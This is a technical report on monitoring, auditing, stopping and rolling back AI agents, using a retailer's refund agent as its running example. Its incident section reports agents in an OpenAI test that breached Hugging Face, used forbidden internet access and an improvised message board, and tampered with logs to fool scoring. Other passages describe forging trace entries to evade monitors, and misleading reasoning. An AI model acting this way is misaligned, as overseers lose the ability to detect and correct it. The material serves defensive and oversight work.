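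Searching and reading long records may take more resources than protecting them, especially if an auditor has to reread every run for each new rule. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each run into a ledger of actions and outcomes, which another model can check against rules written later. In a test on 900 runs, a small model with the ledger scored 0.777 on rules that combined several facts, compared with 0.713 for a larger model that read the full run, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the ledger is a language model's summary, the retailer should use it to find suspicious refunds, then judge them from the original records.

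Privacy is the more serious constraint. A full record may contain customers' addresses, photographs and complaints about their health, as well as secrets such as an access key that the harness passed to a tool. An append-only log makes this worse because it prevents deletion, the usual remedy for a leaked key or an unnecessary address.

Researchers disagree about how much of the agent's reasoning to log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and contracts may forbid logging it. For refunds, the proposed action and its inputs matter more than the reasoning. The agent's stated reason might help explain an error, but it isn't independent evidence of why the agent acted.

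The retailer can reduce the conflict by encrypting sensitive text, storing it separately, and putting only its fingerprint in the protected log. *aiAuthZ* uses this method to erase old text while keeping the chain of fingerprints valid. After the text is erased, an auditor can still see that the agent made a refund and that a rule allowed it, but can no longer read the customer's message. Fingerprints of short or predictable text should use a secret key, as should those of payment references.

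In the flight recorder's design, the software derives each event's encryption key from a key for the whole batch, so it can recreate a destroyed event key if the batch key survives. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that erasing data by destroying keys satisfies data protection law, since the remaining details might still identify someone.

Even an encrypted copy of a password or access key is a risk, so the harness should remove these secrets before it writes anything to the log, and record a key's name instead of its value. If a key does reach the log, the retailer should replace that key immediately.

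Zhao suggests that a second record keep only the fields needed to check the rule. For the £200 approval rule, these would be the refund number, amount, approver and the two times, none of which requires the customer's messages. But the retailer had no rule about catalogue prices before the kettle refund, so a minimal record would have left out the field that explained it. The retailer could keep the minimal record's fields for as long as it needs them for its accounts, and keep the encrypted conversations, tool arguments and results only for the months in which customers usually dispute refunds.

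## Monitors that look for harmful behaviour in the records

An auditor usually opens the records after a complaint. A monitor, which may be a person or a program, reads them routinely, before anyone has reported a problem. If it reads quickly enough, it can also catch a harmful action before the agent carries it out. Automatic monitors come in three main kinds:

| Monitor | What goes in | What comes out | Delay | Cost |
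|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules over sequences of actions | Tool names, arguments, order and sometimes times | The rule and the step that broke it | A tiny fraction of a second | Almost nothing per event |
| Statistical detection of unusual behaviour | Counts and amounts for each run, agent or hour | A score, or an alert when something is far from normal | As long as it takes to collect the counts | Little computing, but staff have to look into the alerts |
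| A language model that reads the trace | The task, recent steps and sometimes the agent's reasoning | A verdict with an explanation | Probably seconds per check | Thousands of tokens per run |

### Rules over sequences of actions

A sequence rule considers an action together with what came before it. The Dogwood rule that adds up refunds on an order does this at the gateway, but only within one session. A monitor can apply the same kind of rule to stored records, which cover every session and can include entries from other systems. It could, for example, search the day's refunds above £200 for any without an earlier approval:

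refund(r) ∧ ¬◆approved(r)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The monitor reports every refund r for which the whole statement is true.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives five general rules of this form. They require earlier approval for deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. The researchers tested the rules by replaying recorded runs from existing test sets. One set was AgentDojo, in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. In runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%.

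Shah and Kathrotia cite the 29.3% and attribute it to the lack of approvals and timestamps in the traces. The original study supports the part about approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so it can never ask for approval. Every payment therefore looks unapproved, and the rule flags payments in general. A better log wouldn't have helped, because there were no approvals to record.

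The missing timestamps probably did not affect this figure, because the five rules accept an approval from any earlier point in the run and so need only the order of events. Rules with time limits, such as one that requires consent within the past 24 hours, do need timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues could test those only on logs they had written themselves.

For a refund agent, the relevant result is worse than the average. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is a normal part of the job. In its travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%, respectively.

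Approvals are more common in τ-bench, a test set that simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. Its instructions tell agents to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs the user gives permission before such a change. Rules about approval could work better on records like these, although τ-bench has no labelled attacks to measure detection against. The retailer's rule should also accept approval only from staff, because a customer who is trying to cheat will confirm her own refund.

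#### More specific rules

A rule can also compare details from different steps. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on payments with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient hasn't appeared in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, this reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. These figures are for the payment rule alone, not all five rules. The banking tasks included only 25 harmless runs, but the new rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless runs pooled from many models. It couldn't have added any, because it flags only transfers that the general rule also flags.

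The more specific rule introduced a new weakness. When the researchers added one line to the trace that listed the attacker's account in the usual format, the monitor accepted the account as known in 94% of the banking attacks it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

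Both versions of the rule gave identical results on records without planted lines, so ordinary testing would not have shown which one was safe. The retailer should therefore test monitors with forged entries, such as a customer's message that contains "Order total: £240", which shouldn't count as an order record.

Small errors in how a monitor sorts tools can also disable it. The software in the study searched tool names for certain words, and its original list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge". This matched the end of "slack", so inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and switched off the rules for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. The retailer can avoid the problem by listing its tools by hand, since a refund agent is unlikely to have more than a few dozen.

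MonPoly, the rule checker used in the study, is fast enough for this work. It processed at least 52,000 events a second with no more than 14 megabytes of memory. At ten events per run, it could check a day's 2,000 refund runs in under half a second. Its warnings would also often come early enough to be useful. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule matched before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule matched at that call, and in the rest no rule matched.

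Sequence rules perform poorly when the harm is in the meaning of a text. On R-Judge, a test set that includes privacy leaks and unsafe advice, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules are suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions.

### Statistical detection of unusual behaviour

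A statistical monitor learns from past records what is normal for some quantity, such as the number of refunds an agent makes in an hour, and raises an alert when the quantity moves too far from normal. This means it doesn't need a rule for each kind of harm.

Whether a monitor catches a bad refund depends heavily on the quantity it tracks. A monitor that tracked only amounts would probably have missed the kettle, because £240 is an ordinary refund. The refund divided by the order's value would have been a better quantity to track, since it is normally 1 or less and was 6 for the kettle. To calculate it, the monitor would need the order record as well as the refund.

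A total can hide one agent's errors. If an average of 2,000 customers a day ask for refunds independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 45, and an alert set three standard deviations above the average would go off at about 2,134. Twenty wrongful refunds added to an average day would leave the total well below that level. But if all 20 came from an agent that normally makes 25 refunds a day, a separate count for that agent would reach 45, above its own alert level of 40. This works only if each agent has its own identity in the payment records. Real demand also varies more than this model assumes, so the retailer would have to set its alert levels from its own refund history.

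A monitor's baseline can also misrepresent normal behaviour. If the returns-checking firm's sub-agent was already overpaying when the retailer collected the baseline, overpayment will count as normal. Conversely, a sale or a faulty batch of kettles can set off alerts even though the agent is working properly.

Counting events also gives little information about how serious they are. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, by agents it was testing in July 2026. The company looked back at a training run for one of the models involved and measured how often agents communicated with one another without authorisation. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that counted every case equally would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to.

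### A language model that reads the trace

A language model can look for problems that no rule or count covers. Given the task and the steps so far, it might detect that the agent has refunded an item the customer wanted to exchange. But each check costs money, and a check made before an action also keeps the customer waiting.

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, try to reduce the cost by auditing only some actions. Their system works as follows:

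1. Before an action runs, ordinary code called a gate compares the action and the earlier trace with a fixed list of rules. A rule may concern one action, such as a shell command, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out.
2. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead without an audit.
3. If a rule matches, a language model reads the task, the agent's recent records and a description of the rule. It returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, with an explanation.
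4. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the agent. The system then blocks the pending action and shuts the agent down.

The gate's rules don't change while agents are running, but another language model writes them beforehand. It starts with a single rule that audits every action that changes something or sends information out. It then studies the harmful runs that the system missed and the harmless ones it flagged, and proposes better rules and better instructions for the auditor. The software keeps a revision only if it raises this score:

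J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start)

With this weighting, halving the use of tokens is worth as much as five percentage points of detection.

The researchers tested the system on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a set of simulated office tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the auditor. The final test had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones:

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
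|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action. Each audit used about the same number of tokens, so the reduction came from running fewer audits. If the retailer's runs were similar, at 2,000 refund runs a day it would use about 29 million tokens instead of 96 million.

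The lower false-alarm rate is less certain because it reflects four flagged runs instead of eight. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, the tuned system flagged 24.2%. The retailer would stop about 118 harmless runs a day at the lower rate and about 484 at the higher one. Harmful runs are also much rarer in practice than in this test, so most alerts would be false. The study reports token counts but not running time, so the retailer would have to measure the delay itself.

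The model caught ten unsafe runs only when it audited every action. In five of them, the gate had let the important action through. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the test set records by the item's number on the page, so the gate couldn't identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor read the important action but underrated its severity.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on groups of agents, running each ten times. The system flagged all 20 attack runs and none of 20 harmless ones. With only ten runs per attack, the true miss rate for either attack could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

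#### When the auditor's provider refuses

Anthropic's safeguards on the auditing model rejected 15 of the tuned system's 347 audit requests, apparently because the traces contained harmful material. The researchers counted each rejection as a detection. That was reasonable, since 14 of the 15 affected runs were unsafe, but those 14 make up almost a quarter of the 59 runs detected. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

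A deployer that uses a hosted model as its monitor should decide in advance how to handle the model's refusal to audit a run. If the software treats the refusal as an error and carries on, the monitor will fail most often on the runs that most need checking. If the software treats it as an alert, the reviewer gets no explanation. In one case, the researchers replaced their audit instructions with neutral ones and still got a refusal. The audit went through only when they removed the word "silently" from a task that asked for screenshots every few seconds.

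### What the model company can read

Those researchers had to find the cause by trial and error because they couldn't see the model company's safety checks. Model developers can usually read three kinds of evidence that deployers often can't.

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. OpenAI runs monitors that read this text together with the agent's actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. A customer who uses a model through an API may receive the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, depending on the provider's terms. A deployer that runs an open model on its own servers can keep all of the reasoning.

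A summary of an agent's reasoning may leave out details that a monitor needs. The refund agent's full reasoning might mention that the order was worth £40 and that the sub-agent had approved £240 anyway, while the summary might read "confirmed the refund amount". A language-model monitor that received only the summary would have no grounds to flag the refund unless it also had the order record. The retailer should check what its provider returns and give the monitor the tool results as well. Even full reasoning needs checking against the agent's actions because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent.

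**Internal safety flags.** Model companies run their own classifiers on customers' traffic. OpenAI describes systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests before they reach its models. The customer may see a refusal, but a request that scores just below the threshold can pass without the customer seeing any sign of it. If the refund agent's scores rose every day for a week, the retailer might have no way of knowing.

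**Patterns across customers.** If someone tried the same trick once on each of 50 retailers' agents, each retailer would see one odd conversation, while the model company they share would receive all 50. Its ability to compare them would depend on its retention terms, and a zero-retention contract would leave it little to review. The returns-checking firm may have a similar advantage, since it handles claims from several retailers.

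The model company also lacks some information. It doesn't know whether a refund went through, or whether a customer's order history makes her claim unlikely, so the retailer can't leave all the monitoring to the model company. Access to the model's reasoning is useful only if someone reads it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents breached Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The breach is unusually good evidence about detection because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside investigators all published accounts of it. It shows how long a well-resourced company can take to notice such an incident. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in its products, so this test doesn't show how often a business agent would do something similar.

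These are the main dates in OpenAI's account:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning inside the research network; responders trace it to a test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An outage sets off an alert; responders find that someone has gained administrator control of a shared service, and take it offline |
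| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production servers early on 11 July. OpenAI's next alert came a little over eight days later and concerned separate activity aimed at OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion by 16 July, although, unlike OpenAI, it couldn't read the agents' reasoning.

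OpenAI had monitors that read reasoning, but it had mostly used them on its own staff's coding agents rather than on research tests like this one. Its security tools did raise alerts, and people responded to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says its incident leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' message board when they dealt with the outage.

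#### Which records made the connection

Neither company's records alone were enough to connect the two incidents. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

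The companies could match their records because both sets contained the same credentials, server name and account. A payment reference links the retailer's trace to the payment company's list in much the same way. The companies matched their records only after one contacted the other, so a retailer that knows whom to call at each supplier could save several days.

Other records later helped to show what had happened. Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI had kept the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July, and it later reviewed the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs. Replacing the service without first copying its storage could have destroyed evidence of what the agents did before the breach.

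An agent could fool a monitor if it can alter the logs the monitor relies on. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved in the unsanctioned activity, and that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to fool the test's scoring software. Zhang and colleagues assume in their tests that attackers can't alter the trace, and they store it where agents can only add to it.

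In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe three outside investigators working at OpenAI for a total of six days. They say OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The public account of how OpenAI handled its alerts therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

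#### Would a better monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company also tested a feature of its coding product in which a second model reviews risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments, it found that the feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tried.

Both claims are plausible, since the agents discussed their plans in text that OpenAI could read. But OpenAI made these claims after learning what the agents had done, and its report doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the reasoning monitor alongside the claim. Monitors can perform much better on cases their developers have already studied. In the gated audit study, the tuned system detected 95.0% of the unsafe runs used to tune it, but only 72.8% in the final test on new tasks. A fairer test of OpenAI's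 monitor would use incidents its developers had not studied, mixed with many ordinary runs.

An earlier alert to staff would also have needed a different response from the ones in June and early July. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. These targets apply to OpenAI's own training, tests and internal coding agents. The retailer would have to set its own targets and decide who answers an alert about the refund agent at night and how long that person may spend deciding whether it is real.

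## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

If the person on call decides that an alert about the refund agent is real, she has to stop the agent before it pays out more money, then deal with the refunds it has already made. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends isolating the agent, saving its logs, conversations and memory, closing the cause, and turning the incident into a test. The retailer also has to find and reverse the wrong refunds, which makes six steps:

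| Step | For the refund agent | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Stop new refunds | Retailer, at its harness and gateway; the payment company can also refuse the key |
| Preserve evidence | Copy logs, conversations and the agent's memory | Each company, for its own records |
| Find the affected refunds | List every refund above its order's value | Retailer, from its orders and the payment company's list |
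| Reverse | Recover the extra £200 for the kettle | Perhaps the payment company, if it hasn't sent the money yet; otherwise the retailer, with the customer's cooperation |
| Correct the control | Fix the catalogue lookup and limit refunds to the order's value | Returns-checking firm for the lookup, retailer for the limit |
| Restart | Let the agent make refunds again | Retailer |

### What each way of stopping leaves running

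| Method | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | New steps in that run | A tool call in progress, the sub-agent's work, scheduled jobs, other sessions |
| Disable the agent's identity | New login tokens | Calls with a token the agent already has, or with a separate key |
| Revoke a credential | New requests with it, at services that check | Work that a service has already accepted, and other credentials created from it |
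| Close the gateway route | New refunds through the gateway | Refunds already sent on, and any traffic that bypasses the gateway |
| Isolate the machine | All traffic to and from the harness | The sub-agent on the returns-checking firm's servers, and jobs waiting at other companies |

Ending a session can fail to stop an action, even on the retailer's own machine. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small scripted workflows and no language model. In at least one setup of each framework, the software reported that the run was cancelled, but the tool's action took effect afterwards. The tool was usually running on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework couldn't interrupt. Each failure affects only the action in progress, which could be a £240 refund.

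Pausing for approval has a similar weakness. In the five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, a second action in the same step went ahead while the first was waiting. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. In more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the weakness had no effect.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework through which every action must pass. In the tests, it blocked all the failures, provided no action could bypass it. The retailer should similarly close the refund route at its gateway before ending the session, so that the gateway blocks any late refund. If it runs several copies of the gateway, it needs confirmation from each one that the route is closed. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) makes this point about withdrawing access across a group of gateways.

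An agent's actions are harder to stop once they reach another company's systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller receives a successful cancellation response and revokes the agent's token, and the local process exits. A worker at another company can still carry out the action because a queue there has already accepted the agent's message. A cancellation response under MCP shows only that the other side has accepted the request to cancel.

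Zhu and Wang propose that every service able to carry out an action should block any use of the withdrawn authority, then report what it had already accepted. In their scripted tests, which used no real providers, software that only cancelled the task still let a scheduled action through, while software that also installed the block refused it. If a provider offers no way to query, block or time out its work, their method returns "indeterminate" instead of "stopped". The retailer should likewise record the sub-agent's status as "indeterminate" until the returns-checking firm confirms that the sub-agent has stopped.

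Stopping too much is also a risk, because the firm's sub-agent handles claims for other retailers and switching it off would interrupt their refunds. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single link in a chain of delegation and keeping any agent that has another valid source of authority. Here, the firm would stop accepting claims from the retailer's agent but keep handling those from other retailers.

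### A disabled identity with a working token

An access token usually contains its own permissions and expiry time and is signed by the login service. A service that receives the token can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the login service, but this check doesn't detect whether an administrator has disabled the agent since the token was issued.

Suppose the refund agent receives a token for the retailer's gateway at 9:30. The token lasts 75 minutes, which Microsoft gives as the average default for its login service, Entra.

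| Time | Event | Gateway that checks only the token | Gateway that also checks for revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The agent receives a token | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| 10:00 | An administrator disables the agent's identity | No change | Learns of the change |
| 10:20 | The agent requests a refund | Allows it | Refuses it |
| 10:45 | The token expires | Refuses it | Refuses it |

From 10:00 the login service stops issuing new tokens, but the old one still works at the first gateway for 45 minutes. At 2,000 refunds a day, spread evenly, the agent would make about 62 more in that time. If it overpaid each by £200, the retailer would lose about £12,400 after it believed it had disabled the agent. A `forbid` rule at the gateway would avoid this, because it applies to the agent whether or not the token is valid.

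Tokens that expire sooner reduce the gap. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives a five-minute lifetime as an example, which would limit the retailer to about seven further refunds. But the agent would need 288 tokens a day instead of about 19, and a short outage at the login service would stop it from working. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

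To check live whether a token has been revoked, a service can ask the login service about every token, which adds a delay to each request, or the login service can notify other services when something changes. Entra uses notifications. Insinuator, a security blog, examined tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own resources and found that 33 of the resources supported these notifications. SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. These times come from three measurements per event, all with user accounts.

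Coverage is narrower for software identities. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it includes only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main programming interface, and excludes identities that Azure manages for its customers. Insinuator also found no public way for other companies to add support to their own services. An outside company's tool server that accepted Entra tokens would therefore probably behave like the first gateway in the table.

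Live checks can even lengthen the gap. Microsoft lets tokens with this protection last up to 28 hours, reasoning that it can revoke them at any time. If Microsoft doesn't cover the triggering event, the longer lifetime makes a stolen token more dangerous. In Insinuator's sample, only seven of the 33 resources issued such long tokens.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation down a chain of agents "largely unsolved" and suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used. A token good for 20 refunds would limit the damage to 20 refunds, however late the revocation arrived.

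### Saving evidence and finding the other refunds

Some ways of stopping an agent destroy the evidence. Microsoft says that deleting an agent in the Microsoft 365 admin center permanently removes it and its files. Blocking the agent is safer because it keeps the files. The retailer should also copy the harness's memory and any waiting jobs before shutting the harness down, and ask its suppliers to pause their usual log deletion.

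The retailer next needs to find out whether the kettle refund was an isolated case. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that whoever finds a bad record can list the actions to correct. The retailer can't follow such links inside the returns-checking firm, but it can still compare every refund with the value of the order. That would find any other refund larger than its order, such as a refund for six kettles when the customer bought one. It would miss a £30 refund on a £40 order if the correct refund was £10.

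### Rollback and compensation

Rollback restores an earlier state. Compensation is a second action that offsets the first. Some actions allow neither.

| Action | Rollback | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong note in the retailer's order database | Restore the earlier version | Add a correction |
| False entry in the agent's memory | Restore an earlier copy | Add a correction, though the agent may still find the old entry |
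| £240 refund that has reached the customer | Not possible | The customer pays back £200 |
| Customer's address sent to a stranger | Not possible | Not possible, since the stranger still knows it |
| Only copy of a photograph deleted | Not possible | Not possible |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent holds from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but doing so doesn't recover money the agent has already spent.

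Restoring only one of the two can cause new harm. If the retailer restores the harness to its state at 13:55, before the 14:03 refund, the agent has no memory of the payment and may refund the kettle again. To address this, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate log of irreversible actions and checks it after a restore. It works only if somebody has marked the action as irreversible. None of the recovery systems in the paper's comparison removes the need to check what outside services have already done.

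Deployers can't rely on tool servers for information about undoing actions. MCP lets a server attach simple labels to its tools, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the labels don't specify which action would reverse a tool's effect, who may perform it, what it would cost or how long it remains possible. The retailer should record these details for each tool before launch.

A harness can then carry out the compensation in order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs each action with another that offsets it and logs every action as it happens. If the task fails, ordinary code works backwards through the log, because a later action may depend on an earlier one. For example, if the agent marks the kettle as returned, issues store credit and then runs into an error, the code cancels the credit before unmarking the return.

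*POLAR* (2026) works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts and shows it to whoever approves the call. A clerk who sees "recovery requires the customer's cooperation" beside a £240 refund might check the refund more carefully than one who sees only the amount.

### How well agents recover in tests

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a common failure in which a service carries out an action but its reply never arrives. An agent that assumes the action failed may repeat it. The benchmark runs each task twice, once normally and once with the lost reply, to separate agents that recover badly from agents that can't do the task at all.

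In the main test, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of normal runs and recovered from the failure in 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Newer commercial models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.1% of the runs it could otherwise complete, and GLM-5.2 in 21.9%. Gemini duplicated an action in 65.6% of all runs with the failure, and GLM in 51.3%.

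The most effective fix was for services to support idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the service can recognise the repeat and return the first result without acting again. Keys made little difference at services that ignored them, but when all 12 test services supported them, the two commercial models recovered in 97.2% of runs and duplicated nothing.

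Recovery also depended on when the failure happened. These results are for the commercial models on four tasks:

| Method | Failure before the change | Failure during the change | Failure after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check the service, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

A half-finished change is the hardest to repair because repeating the request doesn't clean up what the first attempt left behind. Even checking before retrying worked on only one of the four tasks. The services were simulated, with one failure per run, and the check-first method was added after the main study, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real payment systems.

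UndoBench doesn't test whether an agent can reverse a completed mistake, and it doesn't yet cover failures during a reversal. A reversal can fail because it is also a request to an outside service. If the retailer asks for the customer's £200 back and gets no reply, a careless retry could charge her twice.

*Lost in Recovery* (2026) comes closer to testing undo itself by asking agents that operate a computer through its screen to return to an earlier state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA did best but had limited success, and the strongest open-source model recovered less than 1% of the time on average. For now, a reversal written and tested in advance seems more dependable than asking the agent that made a mistake to work out how to undo it.

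### Correcting the control and restarting

The retailer can add the limit on refunds the same day, but the catalogue error will remain until the returns-checking firm fixes it. Before restarting the agent, the retailer should rerun its single-kettle test claim on the new version and replace any key that the agent or an attacker might have copied.

The problem can return if old facts remain in memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents sharing a memory store kept acting on revoked facts. Filtering those facts out of the store stopped the unsafe actions in all 810 cases. If the agent has stored "kettles cost £240", the retailer must keep every agent from retrieving that entry.

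Customers' requests will have built up while the agent was stopped. The harness should check each one against the payment company's list before it sends anything, because some refunds may have gone through just before the stop.

### Stop and restore functions on current platforms

Microsoft's controls act on an agent's identity or its availability to users, while Stripe's act on the agent's access to Stripe's payment tools.

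| | Microsoft Entra | Microsoft 365 admin center | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Disable one agent, all agents from one template, or every agent | Block or delete an agent | Switch off the tool server for a team, or revoke a user's sessions |
| Restore | Lift the block; deleted identities first go through a soft-delete stage | Unblock; deletion is permanent | Presumably, switch the server on again |
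| Agents built elsewhere | Those that log in with an Entra identity | Some, depending on how they connect | Any that use Stripe's server |
| Record of the intervention | Audit and sign-in logs | The guide to these actions doesn't mention one | Security history of changes to keys, roles and settings |

None of these functions reverses a refund.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says that Entra logs agent activity under older names. For example, the creation of an agent identity appears as "add service principal", so an investigator has to check the `agentType` field. Disabling an agent presumably appears in the same log, though the page's example covers only creation. The page also warns that a broad block may make other features fail quietly and lead staff to use ordinary software identities, which are harder to recognise as agents.

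Entra can cover agents on AWS and other platforms if their developers connect them to its identity service, as Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) shows. Disabling an agent's Entra identity wouldn't affect a payment key stored elsewhere. Microsoft claims that disabling an agent template, or "blueprint," "instantly shuts down all associated agents". That is doubtful for an agent that already holds a valid token, since Entra re-evaluates access policies when an agent requests a token, according to Microsoft's documentation.

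The admin center's "Block" button can also be misleading, because blocking an agent built in Foundry affects only its availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. If the retailer had built its refund agent in Foundry and then blocked it, customers could still use it on the retailer's website.

Agent 365 is meant to have wider reach. Microsoft describes a quarantine that prevents unapproved agents from connecting to other agents or company resources. Microsoft (2026) also describes policies that block common ways of running OpenClaw on employees' own Windows devices, and it plans to cover other agents later. Neither the quarantine nor the policies reach the returns-checking firm's servers.

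*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia says its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. A mistaken refund doesn't cross that kind of boundary, so it wouldn't trigger Sentry.

### Automatic remediation

Speed is the best reason to let software respond without waiting for a person. Even if the retailer matched OpenAI's target of deciding within an hour of a flag, its agent could make about 83 refunds in that hour. Software could close the gateway route in seconds, even at night. *AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's own loop, which makes the response fast, but Khan's results suggest keeping the final stop outside the harness.

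False alarms are the main drawback. The tuned monitor described earlier would flag between 118 and 484 harmless refund runs a day at the retailer's volume. If every flag shut down the whole agent, it would shut down about every 12 minutes even at the lower figure.

A repair agent would also need powerful access, perhaps to revoke keys, change records and move money, so an attacker who hijacked it could do more damage than the refund agent could. Ordinary automation has a similar problem. Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365* describes an action that deletes a blueprint and every agent identity created from it, and advises disabling the blueprint first if it may still be in use.

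Current models are also poor at repairing damage. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models the disk contents and security alerts of ten compromised machines. The models reliably found the problems behind the alerts, but none found and fixed every problem on even one machine.

A staged response uses automation for quick steps that are easy to reverse and leaves the rest to people:

| Evidence | Automatic step | Decision for a person |
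|---|---|---|
| A monitor flags one refund | Hold that refund | Release or reject it |
| Several held refunds turn out to be wrong | Hold all refunds, but keep answering questions | Find the cause |
| A refund above its order's value goes through | Close the refund route | Revoke keys, recover money and restart |

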